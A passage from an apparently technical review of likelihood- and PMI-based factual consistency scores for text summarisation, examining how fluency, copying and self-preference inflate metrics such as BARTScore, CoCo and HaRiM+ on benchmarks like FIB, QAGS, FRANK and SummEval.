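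Plain likelihood did better than mean PMI in two situations, for different reasons. One was against inconsistent copies, where total log-likelihood scored the reference above the copy in 16.6% of cases and mean PMI in 9.2%. Tam and colleagues suggest that likelihood is less biased towards copied text than PMI is. However, mean log-likelihood scored the reference higher in only 1.8% of cases, and averaging can only reverse the order if the extract is longer than the reference. Total log-likelihood was helped by its bias against long summaries, and it scored the reference higher just as rarely when the copy was consistent (16.7%). Total PMI tends to favour longer extracts instead, because each copied token adds to it.

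Length does not explain the result on synthetic errors, where mean log-likelihood was almost as accurate as the total. Here Tam and colleagues' explanation is more convincing. The edits often produce clumsy text, which has a low probability whatever the article says. BLOOM's results for each kind of edit on XSum mostly fit this:

| Edit | Mean log-likelihood | Mean PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun swap | 100.0% | 66.5% |
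| Negation | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Date swap | 98.2% | 60.0% |
| Name swap | 95.3% | 72.1% |
| Number swap | 92.6% | 67.6% |

A wrong pronoun often clashes with the rest of the sentence, so a model can detect it without seeing the article. Likelihood was least accurate on wrong numbers, which usually leave the grammar intact. Its accuracy on them was still high, at 92.6%, perhaps because many swapped numbers are implausible in their new context.

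PMI can fail on these edits because the swapped word comes from the article, so the article can make the wrong phrase more likely too. Suppose the correct phrase has a total log-probability of −1 with the article and −4 without it, and the wrong phrase has −7 with it and −12 without it. Likelihood ranks the correct phrase higher by 6. PMI ranks the wrong phrase higher, even though it is still unlikely, because the article raises its log-probability by 5, compared with 3 for the correct phrase.

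Likelihood's performance on synthetic errors is a poor guide to its performance on a summariser's own mistakes. Mean log-likelihood scored 97.8% on synthetic XSum errors but only 32.1% on machine-generated ones, while the score for mean PMI hardly changed.

Tam and colleagues made a third set of wrong summaries by masking many of the names and other entities in a reference summary and having a model fill the gaps. They kept only the results that annotators found inconsistent. These were easier to detect than the machine errors. On XSum, BLOOM's accuracy was 88.1% with mean PMI and 73.1% with mean log-likelihood.

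### Models scoring their own errors

Tam and colleagues also had the seven XSum summarisers score one another's inconsistent summaries against the checked references. In the table, "own" is a model's accuracy on its own errors, and "others" is the average accuracy of the other six models on those errors.

| Summariser that made the errors | Mean log-likelihood, own | Mean log-likelihood, others | Mean PMI, own | Mean PMI, others |
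|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0% | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| BART-large | 0% | 4% | 24% | 40% |
| DistilBART | 0% | 5% | 17% | 40% |
| PEGASUS | 0% | 7% | 23% | 37% |
| DistilPEGASUS | 0% | 5% | 20% | 42% |
| T5-large | 0.2% | 68% | 32% | 89% |
| BLOOM-560m | 0.4% | 94% | 53% | 96% |

With mean log-likelihood, five of the seven models never scored a reference summary above their own inconsistent summary. This is almost inevitable, because each model had written its summary by choosing the most probable token at every step. He et al. had found that models score their own summaries highest, but some of those summaries may have deserved it, whereas annotators had judged all the model-written summaries here to be inconsistent.

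Using a different model as the scorer gave only limited help. With mean log-likelihood, the other six models rarely caught BART-large's errors, although they caught most of BLOOM-560m's. Tam and colleagues do not explain this difference. Perhaps BLOOM-560m, a much smaller relative of BLOOM, wrote less natural text. PMI improved nearly every result, but most models still favoured their own errors over the reference.

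*HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of the same thing in a score that adds a hallucination penalty to the mean log-likelihood. BART fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail was used both to summarise a football report and to score the result. Its summary put Yaya Touré on the substitutes' bench, although the report describes him getting his team "back in the game" late on. That summary scored 1.98 higher than the human reference, while negating a fact in the reference lowered the reference's score by only 0.19.

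### Whether fine-tuned BART favours abstractive summaries

FIB's models strongly favoured copied text, but Son and colleagues report the opposite bias in scores based on BART fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, which they say "prefer outputs from abstractive system". Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, citing Son and colleagues.

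As evidence, Son and colleagues report that on *SummEval*, BART's log-likelihood had an average Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.266 for abstractive summaries and 0.160 for extractive ones. BART's ranking therefore agreed more closely with the human ranking among abstractive summaries than among extractive ones. The correlations don't indicate which group BART scored higher, because adding 10 to the score of every extractive summary would leave both unchanged.

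Yuan and colleagues make the more limited claim that BARTScore is worse at telling good extractive systems from bad ones. They compared its ranking of 24 systems, 10 extractive and 14 abstractive, with a human ranking on the REALSumm dataset. But the human ratings measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers, not its consistency with the article. For coverage ratings, Yuan and colleagues compute the probability of the reference given the summary, so the result does not show how BARTScore scores sentences copied from a document.

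Neither result conflicts with FIB, and more direct evidence suggests that fine-tuned BART also assigns higher likelihood to copied text. Song and colleagues' CNN/Daily Mail model gave content words a far higher average probability in extractive summaries than in abstractive ones. BART may still score its own summaries above a plain extract, as in the football example, but that is self-preference, and a BART summary can contain a lot of copied text.

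Fine-tuning does not seem to reverse the preference for copied sentences in FIB either. T0 and FLAN-T5 were trained on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, yet with mean log-likelihood they scored the reference above an inconsistent sentence copied from the document in only 6% to 12% of pairs. T5-LM-Adapt, a related model without that training, did so in 5% to 7%, and the GPT, OPT and BLOOM models in 1% to 3%. The prompt could also matter, but the published results are medians over three prompts, so we can't tell how much.

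Jia and colleagues add that scores from LLaMA, a general language model not fine-tuned for summarization, lack the supposed bias. They infer this from how well those scores rank the 16 systems in *SummEval*. With LLaMA, Son and colleagues' hallucination penalty had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the human consistency ratings, while Jia and colleagues describe the ranking from the BART version as poor.

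But a preference for copying could itself help produce such a correlation. Jia and colleagues note that extractive systems are generally more faithful, so a model that gives copied text higher scores will tend to rank them near the top. LLaMA's good ranking is therefore compatible with the same preference that FIB found in other general language models, and word overlap with the article may explain part of the agreement with human raters.

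## How fluency inflates agreement with human ratings

On some benchmarks, BARTScore agrees closely with human judgement. Rank19 has 373 sentences from CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with one accurate and one inaccurate summary sentence by the same summariser. Yuan and colleagues found that BARTScore, using the BART model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, scored the accurate sentence higher in 83.6% of pairs. People picked it in 83.9%, a difference of one pair, and FactCC scored it higher in 70.0%. QAGS-CNN is a set of 235 rated CNN/Daily Mail summaries from Wang, Cho and Lewis's *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020). BARTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.735 with those human ratings, while no rival metric exceeded 0.576.

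These are the strongest results in favour of likelihood, and they look hard to reconcile with FIB, where mean log-likelihood was usually higher for a machine's error than for a checked reference. The results differ partly because a machine wrote both sentences in each Rank19 pair, so the wide gap in probability between machine and human text does not affect the comparison. Fluency may also confound the results and account for some of the agreement with human ratings.

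### Strong results on CNN/Daily Mail, weak ones on XSum

Wang and colleagues also collected ratings for 239 XSum summaries, a set known as QAGS-XSUM. BARTScore does far worse on this set, and Jia and colleagues later reported even worse results.

| Test set | Measure | Yuan and colleagues, BART without fine-tuning | Yuan and colleagues, fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | Jia and colleagues, fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail |
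|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank19 | Accuracy | 0.684 | 0.836 | – |
| QAGS-CNN | Pearson correlation | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| QAGS-XSUM | Pearson correlation | 0.009 | 0.184 | 0.080 |

Jia and colleagues' figures are not a fully independent check. All 15 BARTScore correlations that also appear in Son and colleagues' paper, published a year earlier, match to the last digit.

It is unclear why these figures differ from the originals. Both groups used a publicly available BART model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, apparently the same one. A difference in how they prepared the text or cut long articles seems more likely than a difference in how they combined the annotators' votes, though neither paper gives enough detail to tell. They may have combined the votes differently, since Wang and colleagues took a majority vote on each sentence and Son and colleagues describe a plain average. But that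 would probably have shifted the other metrics too, and ROUGE-2 computed against the article hardly changed (0.459 and 0.475 on QAGS-CNN, 0.097 and 0.107 on QAGS-XSUM).

The XSum result is also fragile. Yuan and colleagues tried four versions of BARTScore on it, and the correlations were all weak, ranging from 0.009 to 0.184. People usually quote the highest of the four. With 239 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around 0.184 runs from about 0.06 to 0.30, and the interval around 0.080 includes zero.

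Jia and colleagues also measured BARTScore's balanced accuracy on the six datasets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark. It ranged from 56.9% on XSumFaith, which uses Maynez and colleagues' annotations, to 80.2% on FRANK. It was only 62.5% on CoGenSumm, which comes from the same 2019 study as Rank19 but requires a threshold instead of a choice between two sentences.

### How a fluency detector can seem to detect errors

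Suppose weaker summarisers write clumsier sentences and also make more factual errors. A score that measured only fluency would then give low marks to their summaries, many of which would be inconsistent. It would seem to detect factual errors without comparing the summaries with the article. If every summary were equally fluent, the score could not distinguish consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

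The error rates in FRANK show how much a score could gain in this way. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had three crowd workers check each sentence of 2,250 machine summaries. Five systems summarised 250 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and four summarised 250 XSum articles. On CNN/Daily Mail, two older systems made errors in 74% and 62% of their summaries, and the other three in 23% to 27%. The two older systems use LSTMs, a type of neural network that predates the transformer, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that severe grammatical errors made up a larger share of LSTM systems' mistakes.

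A rule that flagged every summary from those two systems would catch 64% of the inconsistent CNN/Daily Mail summaries and pass 78% of the consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. A score equal to each system's error rate would correlate with the yes-or-no labels at 0.43 in absolute value. Jia and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.561 for BARTScore on these summaries. They used graded ratings, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable, but BARTScore probably reflects more than which system wrote the summary.

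The 80.2% balanced accuracy on FRANK is less impressive than it looks, because the test pools XSum and CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Errors appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail ones. Flagging every XSum summary and no others would give a balanced accuracy of about 77%, and also flagging summaries from the two weak CNN/Daily Mail systems would give 78%. Laban and colleagues' version of FRANK may have slightly different proportions. A model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail could easily pick up much of this difference, since XSum summaries are written in a different style from its training data.

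A single system wrote all 235 QAGS-CNN summaries, so differences between systems cannot explain the 0.735 there. But its summaries could still vary in fluency, and the same system made errors in 62% of its FRANK summaries. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so fluency directly affected the ratings. FRANK has a milder rule, under which bad grammar counts as an error only if it makes the sentence meaningless. The QAGS-XSUM summaries came from BART, which rarely writes ungrammatical sentences, so detecting them could do little to improve a score's agreement with the ratings there.

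BARTScore tracks fluency and coherence (how well the sentences fit together) about as well as it tracks consistency. On *SummEval*, Yuan and colleagues found Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.382 for consistency, 0.356 for fluency and 0.448 for coherence. When Son and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 16 systems, the Pearson correlations were 0.301 for consistency, 0.423 for fluency and 0.812 for coherence. Sixteen systems are too few for precise estimates, but if the score mainly measured consistency, its correlation with consistency should be the highest of the three.

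Machine translation provides some counterevidence. When Yuan and colleagues restricted their test to progressively better systems, BARTScore's agreement with human ratings fell more slowly than that of most other metrics. But BARTScore was comparing translations with human references, so the result may not apply to summaries scored against an article.

### Other reasons for the fall on XSum

Copying also differs between QAGS-CNN and QAGS-XSUM, and it is the most serious rival to fluency as an explanation for BARTScore's fall in correlation. Son and colleagues tested a crude measure that counts the four-word sequences in a summary that are missing from the article, with the sign reversed so that copied text scores higher. It correlated with the human ratings at 0.600 on QAGS-CNN and 0.107 on QAGS-XSUM. This is nearly the same fall as BARTScore's, although the measure uses no language model.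 The annotation instructions again contributed, because Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark sentences copied from the article as consistent.

Copying and fluency are also hard to separate. A copied sentence is usually fluent because a journalist wrote it, and a summariser that rewrites badly will lose both fluency and accuracy. QAGS has no fluency ratings, so we can't use it to tell whether copying or fluency matters more.

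BARTScore's training on CNN/Daily Mail rather than XSum seems less important, because BART without any summarization fine-tuning fell even further, from 0.661 to 0.009. Fine-tuning on XSum would not be a safe remedy either. Son and colleagues chose not to use such a model, even if it correlated better on XSum summaries, because most summaries from models trained that way contain errors.

Noisy ratings explain only a little of the difference in correlation between QAGS-CNN and QAGS-XSUM. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.51 on QAGS-CNN and 0.34 on QAGS-XSUM. If these figures are the reliability of one annotator, the combined ratings of three have a reliability of about 0.76 and 0.61. A perfect metric could then reach a correlation of at most about 0.87 and 0.78, the square roots of those reliabilities. The extra noise in QAGS-XSUM would therefore have lowered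 a correlation of 0.735 to about 0.66.

Self-preference may also contribute, because BART wrote the QAGS-XSUM summaries and a closely related BART model scored them.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities agree once a third has been taken into account. To control for fluency, one fits a straight line that predicts the score from fluency, and another that predicts the human consistency rating from fluency. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained. For a score $s$, a human rating $h$ and fluency $f$, it equals

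$$r_{sh \cdot f} = \frac{r_{sh} - r_{sf}\, r_{hf}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sf}^2)(1 - r_{hf}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the human rating and 0.6 with fluency, and the human rating has a correlation of 0.5 with fluency. Then

$$r_{sh \cdot f} = \frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.25)}} = \frac{0.20}{0.69} = 0.29$$

Controlling for fluency reduces the variance shared by the score and the rating from 25% to 8%. If fluency were the only link between them, their original correlation would have been 0.30 and their partial correlation zero.

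This adjustment can remove too little because noise in the fluency ratings weakens both correlations that involve fluency. If the reliability of the fluency ratings in this example were 0.6, the product $0.6 \times 0.5$ should have been $0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5$, and fluency would account for all of the agreement. The adjustment can also remove too much if raters marked a summary down for fluency because a factual error had made it confusing.

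*Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.36 between the experts' consistency and fluency ratings on *SummEval*. Also on *SummEval*, Son and colleagues report Kendall correlations for BARTScore of 0.197 with consistency and 0.181 with fluency. The same formula, which also applies to Kendall's coefficient, gives a partial correlation of 0.14 between BARTScore and consistency, controlling for fluency. By this rough estimate, fluency would account for about a quarter of BARTScore's agreement with the consistency ratings, or more if the fluency ratings are noisy.

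We can also control for copying on QAGS-CNN if we assume how strongly BARTScore correlates with it. On FRANK's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Son and colleagues' own likelihood-based score had a correlation above 0.6 with their measure of copying. If BARTScore's correlation with copying on QAGS-CNN is 0.65, its correlation with the human ratings falls from 0.673 to 0.47 after controlling for copying. So copying may explain more of BARTScore's agreement with the ratings than fluency does, but even after accounting for both, some of that agreement probably reflects real sensitivity to errors.

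### Whether to control for the summarization system

Pagnoni and colleagues recommend controlling for the dataset and for the system that wrote each summary. They plotted human ratings against the scores of two metrics, FactCC and FEQA, which generates questions and answers from the summary. For both metrics, the line fitted to all the summaries was much steeper than the lines fitted to each system's summaries. FEQA's lines for individual systems were almost flat, so the metric seemed to work on the pooled data but was almost no help in identifying which of a given system's summaries were wrong.

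When partial correlation controls for a category such as the system, it amounts to subtracting each system's average score and average rating, then correlating what remains. Son and colleagues published ordinary correlations for the same metrics on FRANK, mostly from the same stored scores, so comparing the two sets shows the effect of the adjustment. DAE, in the table, checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary.

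| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail, ordinary | CNN/Daily Mail, partial | XSum, ordinary | XSum, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| QAGS | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, where the systems' error rates ranged from 23% to 74%, the adjustment reduced the three positive correlations by amounts ranging from a quarter to more than half. On XSum, where every system made errors in over 80% of its summaries, the adjustment made little difference. This pattern would be expected if differences between systems had inflated the unadjusted correlations. Pagnoni and colleagues did not test BARTScore, which appeared later the same year.

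They also found that FactCC, DAE and QAGS did better on CNN/Daily Mail summaries from systems without pretraining than on those from pretrained ones. They suggest that the artificial errors used to train entailment checkers resemble the older systems' mistakes. But QAGS did not learn from artificial errors, so the older systems' mistakes may have been easier to detect.

Later work on FRANK has also used partial correlations, including *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (2023). Son and colleagues chose not to, because they argue that a metric receives only the text, not the identity of the system that wrote it. In their diagram, the system influences the text, and the text determines both the metric's score and the human rating. Once the text is known, the system adds no information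 about either, so they see no reason to control for it.

The diagram by Son and colleagues is right, but the conclusion does not follow. A correlation across summaries compares many different texts rather than holding the text fixed, and the system affects both their fluency and their accuracy. A metric that responds only to fluency would therefore still correlate with the human ratings, through the path shown in the diagram.

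A stronger objection to the partial correlation, which controls for the summarisation system, is that it discards useful information. Some systems are more accurate than others, and anyone choosing between them wants a metric that reflects those differences. Controlling for the system also doesn't remove any differences in fluency among summaries from the same system. The ordinary correlation is relevant to comparing a varied group of systems, while the partial correlation is relevant to finding bad summaries from a single system, which is what someone who already uses one summariser needs.

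### Trained checkers and word overlap

Copying can mislead researchers in the same way as fluency. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto call a property spurious if it correlates with human ratings in the evaluation data but would not in a carefully constructed test. They give the example of a dialogue benchmark whose replies are all either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense, on which a grammar checker would do extremely well.

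For summaries, the study tested FactCC and DAE, both trained to detect errors. It did not test BARTScore, and it examined perplexity only for dialogue. The spurious properties it examined for summaries were two kinds of word overlap. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that appear in the article, and density reflects the length of the passages the summary copies. On *SummEval*, density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. DAE's correlation was 0.38 with human ratings but 0.76 with density, and FactCC's correlations were 0.36 and 0.59.

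They then measured how often each score ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the human raters. They repeated this for the systems that copied relatively little (density below 30) but still had an average human consistency rating above 4.5 out of 5.

| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, consistent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
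| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the better abstractive systems, the two trained checkers did worse than guessing. These systems all had ratings between 4.5 and 5, so some of the human rankings may be close to ties, but density stops being useful once systems copy similar amounts.

The checker in the last row has an encoder that feeds two predictors, one for consistency and one for density. Training reverses the density predictor's signal, which pushes the encoder to discard information about copying. A version of FactCC on the same type of encoder reached only 27.7% on the abstractive systems, so the improvement did not come from the encoder alone. The checker also did better than density on the full set of systems, which suggests that ignoring copying need not reduce accuracy.

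*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests newer metrics on summaries sorted by how easily a small classifier could predict their human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Every metric did best on the easy summaries, and even specialised and prompt-based metrics had difficulty with the hard ones. The easy summaries may also be easier for other reasons, but a benchmark full of them will make any metric look better.

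### Ratings for several qualities at once

Ernst and colleagues looked for the same problem in *SummEval*, where experts rated consistency, fluency, coherence and relevance separately. Most of the metrics they studied compare a summary with a human-written reference and are meant to measure relevance, but some agreed closely with ratings of other qualities. ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with consistency ratings across systems.

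To test whether ROUGE-3 could detect inconsistency, Ernst and colleagues replaced every person's name in one system's summaries at a time with another name from the same article. They then checked whether that system fell below any system that had originally scored significantly lower. Only 2 of the 17 systems did. They ran similar tests on the best metric for fluency, using uninflected verbs, and the best metric for coherence, using shuffled sentences, and no system fell in this way. When they rated a sample of nine corrupted systems by hand, all nine dropped.

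The high correlations may arise because human ratings of different qualities rise and fall together. Consistency and fluency ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 across systems and 0.36 across individual summaries. Developers try to improve every quality at once, so a better system tends to be better at all of them. A metric that measures one quality will therefore seem to measure the others.

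An alternative to partial correlation is to sort summaries into five groups by their rating for one quality, calculate the correlation within each group, and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. This method does not assume linear relationships. Holding fluency roughly constant this way cut the correlation between the two human ratings from 0.36 to 0.11.

Holding relevance constant changed the typical relevance metric's correlation with consistency by 66%, and holding fluency constant changed it by 30%. The 30% change is close to the reduction of about a quarter estimated above for BARTScore, though the metrics are quite different. For metrics that count new word sequences, holding fluency constant changed the correlation with consistency by only 22%. Ernst and colleagues suspect that the amount of copying in a summary affects both its consistency and its fluency. If so,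 copying explains some of the apparent effect of fluency in *SummEval*.

### Three checks

Anyone with a set of rated summaries can test how much of a score's success depends on the document, for example by comparing pairs of equally fluent summaries, one accurate and one wrong. Ma and colleagues' *BUMP* pairs come close to this, since the two summaries in each pair differ by a single edit. BARTScore ranked 91.9% of the pairs correctly when the researchers had specified the type of error, and 93.4% when the annotators had chosen it freely. On the pooled summaries, its area under the ROC curve was only 0.601 and 0.574, respectively.

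Even a single edit can affect fluency. One annotator changed "was hit" to "pummeled", producing "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods", which a model could score lower without seeing the source article. Another changed a "communal" lift shaft to a "private" one, which reads well. It therefore helps to score both versions without the document and keep only pairs with nearly equal scores, although likelihood and PMI rank such pairs identically. Another test is to add more errors to a summary and check whether its score keeps falling, since *GO FIGURE* (2020) requires a score to track how inconsistent a summary is.

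The second check is to score each summary against an unrelated document of similar length, then correlate those scores with the original human ratings. An unrelated document contains no evidence about whether the summary is consistent with its own source, so any correlation must come from the summary's wording, length or subject. Suppose the correlation with the ratings is 0.50 with the right documents and 0.35 with unrelated ones, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. Controlling for the unrelated-document scores then lowers the correlation for the right documents from 0.50 to 0.38. This check does not detect a preference for copying, because the copied phrases are missing from the unrelated document.

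For the third check, one calculates each summary's mean log-probability without a document and controls for it directly. The likelihood score is this prior plus the gain from the document. A straight line fitted to the prior removes the prior completely, so what remains of the likelihood is exactly what remains of the gain:

$$r_{\text{likelihood},\,h \,\cdot\, \text{prior}} = r_{\text{PMI},\,h \,\cdot\, \text{prior}}$$

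Like the equal-prior pairs, this check cannot show whether likelihood or PMI is the better measure. A result near zero would mean that the document's contribution has no linear relationship with the human ratings beyond what the prior predicts. A clearly positive result could still come from copying, so density should also be controlled for, as should the system if several systems wrote the summaries.

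## Removing the language prior from the score

BARTScore includes the full language prior, so the natural correction is to estimate the prior and subtract it. This requires choosing what to give the model in place of the document and whether to compare probabilities or their logarithms. The second choice can matter as much as the first, but published tests seldom separate their effects.

### Masking the relevant passages

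Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced a score called CoCo ("counterfactual consistency") in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, the facts of an event and the language prior both shape the document, since journalists also rely on familiar wording. The document and the language prior both shape the summary. Only the arrow from the document to the summary concerns consistency, so they try to measure that effect alone.

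Let $Y_{x,k}$ be the model's output given the document $x$ and the prior $k$, with an asterisk marking whichever is absent. The total effect of both is $Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$, and the effect of the prior alone is $Y_{x^*,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k}$$

which is the difference between running the model with the document and without it. The terms that call for a model with no prior cancel, which is fortunate because nobody can build one. The argument leaves open what $Y$ should be. If it is a log-probability, the difference is PMI, but Xie and colleagues chose the plain probability.

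They also decided against an empty document. A summarisation model has never seen one in training, and they warn that it may then give every word a probability near zero. CoCo instead hides the parts of the document that relate to the summary:

1. Select the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs, with a part-of-speech tagger.
2. Mask the related parts of the document. The mask can cover single words, five-word spans, whole sentences or the whole document.
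3. Feed the summary to BART token by token, once with the full document $x$ and once with the masked document $x'$.
4. Average the drop in probability over the key words $Y'$:

$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|} \sum_{y_t \in Y'} \big[p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\big]$$

Very predictable words such as "of" would otherwise dominate the average.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, an article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary begins "The American completed 11 holes". Woods is American, but the article does not mention it, so the word is factual but inconsistent with the article. CoCo gives "American" 0.025, "Augusta" 0.41 and "Monday" 0.63. These scores are in the right order, but the subtraction may not be the reason. A word's probability can't drop by more than its starting value, so if BART gave "American"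 only 0.025 with the full article, its score would be 0.025 or less whatever was subtracted. Xie and colleagues do not report the probabilities before subtraction.

Comparing probabilities also brings back some of the bias toward usual words that subtraction is meant to remove. In the earlier example, the document raised the usual word's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 and its synonym's from 0.01 to 0.1. The two words have the same PMI, but CoCo gives the usual word 0.45 and the synonym only 0.09. Masking may add to this bias. If the summary has "shut" where the article has "close", a mask that covers only the summary's own words could leave "close" visible, and the probability of "shut" would hardly fall. Sentence masks reduce this risk because a match on any other key word hides the whole sentence, including "close".

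With sentence masks, CoCo had a Pearson correlation of 0.588 with the human ratings on QAGS-CNN and 0.241 on QAGS-XSUM. The other masks had correlations between 0.553 and 0.573 on QAGS-CNN and between 0.187 and 0.196 on QAGS-XSUM. Xie and colleagues suggest that a small mask lets the model predict the hidden words from their surroundings, while a very large one pushes all the probabilities towards zero.

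Xie and colleagues did not test plain likelihood. Yuan and colleagues reported 0.735 on QAGS-CNN and 0.184 on QAGS-XSUM for BARTScore, so CoCo looks worse on the first and better on the second. But for the XSum summaries, Xie and colleagues used a BART model fine-tuned on XSum, whereas BARTScore used one fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail. Jia and colleagues later reran CoCo with BART and got 0.717 and 0.165 with sentence masks, against 0.673 and 0.080 for BARTScore. Sentence masks were their worst option on QAGS-XSUM and five-word masks their best, at 0.253, so the right mask seems to depend on the set-up.

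Even the rerun can't show that the improvement comes from removing the prior, because CoCo also scores only key words and uses probabilities instead of log probabilities. The comparison lacks a baseline that averages $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the same key words without subtracting anything.

### A penalty that depends on the prior

HaRiM+, from Son and colleagues, keeps the mean log-likelihood and subtracts a penalty. They adapted the penalty from a training objective for machine translation, which was meant to stop a decoder from relying too much on the words it had already written. Let $p_t$ be a token's probability with the document and $q_t$ its probability with an empty one. Then

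$$\text{HaRiM} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} (1 - p_t)\big(1 - (p_t - q_t)\big)$$

$$\text{HaRiM+} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t - 7 \times \text{HaRiM}$$

The table applies this to four invented tokens and adds the quantities CoCo and PMI would use, taking $q$ as the probability without the document in each case.

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Penalty | HaRiM+ | $p - q$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
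| Unsupported guess | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 | −6.0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Supported detail | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −4.7 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Confident hallucination | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Supported, in rare wording | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.90 | −9.3 | 0.05 | 3.9 |

The first two rows show the intended effect. The tokens have the same likelihood, and the penalty is larger for the one that the document did little to predict. But the confident hallucination gets by far the best HaRiM+ score of the four, and the accurate token in rare wording gets the worst, even though the document made it 50 times as probable. Expanding the penalty explains why:

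$$(1-p)(1-p+q) = (1-p)^2 + q(1-p)$$

The first part does not involve the prior, and the second disappears as $p$ approaches 1. Son and colleagues note that the penalty depends heavily on $p$.

PMI separates the supported tokens from the other two, but it can't single out the hallucination either. In an accurate summary, "of" could easily have a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it. A score based only on these two probabilities can't distinguish the harmless "of" from the confident hallucination.

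Son and colleagues compared HaRiM+ with BARTScore using the same BART model. HaRiM+ had a higher Kendall's correlation with consistency ratings on SummEval (0.251 versus 0.197), but only a slightly higher one on FRANK's CNN/Daily Mail summaries (0.424 versus 0.413) and on QAGS-CNN (0.478 versus 0.470). On the two sets of XSum summaries, the correlations differed by 0.004 or less. They chose the weight of 7 from seven candidates between 0.1 and 20, mainly by its correlation with human ratings, so the smallest gains may come from that choice.

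Adding the likelihood to the penalty is not clearly useful. Averaged over the four *SummEval* qualities, the correlation was 0.238 for log-likelihood, 0.279 for the penalty alone and 0.265 for both together, although the combination did slightly better with two other versions of BART. Son and colleagues credit the prior with much of the benefit, but the ablation does not isolate its effect, because the penalty also replaces $\log p$ with $(1-p)^2$, which limits how much one very improbable token can lower the score. Setting $q$ to zero throughout would show how much the prior contributes.

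The penalty can miss an error that misplaces a name from the article, as one of their examples shows. In the article, a schoolboy named Frankie Franz watches a video of the Barcelona player Martin Montoya kicking a ball through a basketball hoop, and repeats the trick. Changing the reference summary so that Montoya watched the video raised its score from 3.74 to 3.79, while negating the same sentence lowered it to 3.39. (The formula can't produce positive scores, so they must have shifted or rescaled the results, but the order is still informative.) Because Montoya's name appears in the article, BART can assign it a fairly high probability even in the wrong place.

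### Whether an empty document gives a usable prior

Son and colleagues use the empty input that Xie and colleagues rejected. To justify it, they computed the penalty once with a separate language model and once with an empty document, and the two versions correlated at 0.997. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the penalty depends on $p$, which is the same in both versions. The versions would agree closely even if their estimates of $q$ differed a good deal.

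The effect of a bad estimate of $q$ depends on the formula. Take a token with $p = 0.3$, and suppose one method estimates $q$ as 0.001 and another as 0.0001. CoCo's difference is about 0.30 and HaRiM+'s penalty is about 0.49 with either estimate, but PMI is 5.7 with the first and 8.0 with the second. Using an empty document to estimate $q$ is therefore fairly safe in HaRiM+ and much riskier in PMI, where errors of this size could outweigh the real differences between summaries.

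Jia and colleagues' rerun of CoCo also casts some doubt on the objection to removing the whole document. Masking the whole document gave 0.716 on QAGS-CNN, practically the same as masking sentences, and 0.221 on QAGS-XSUM, which was better. However, a fully masked document differs from an empty one, since the model may receive a long row of mask symbols, and BART learned to handle masks in pretraining.

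### Adding the summary to the input

She, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *CoP*, object to masking for a different reason. A document full of gaps is no longer fluent, so the change in probability partly reflects the damaged text. They leave the document intact and add the summary itself to the input. If the document already supports the summary, a copy of it should make little difference. If the summary contains something new, the copy should make it much easier to predict. In logarithms, averaged over the summary, the score is

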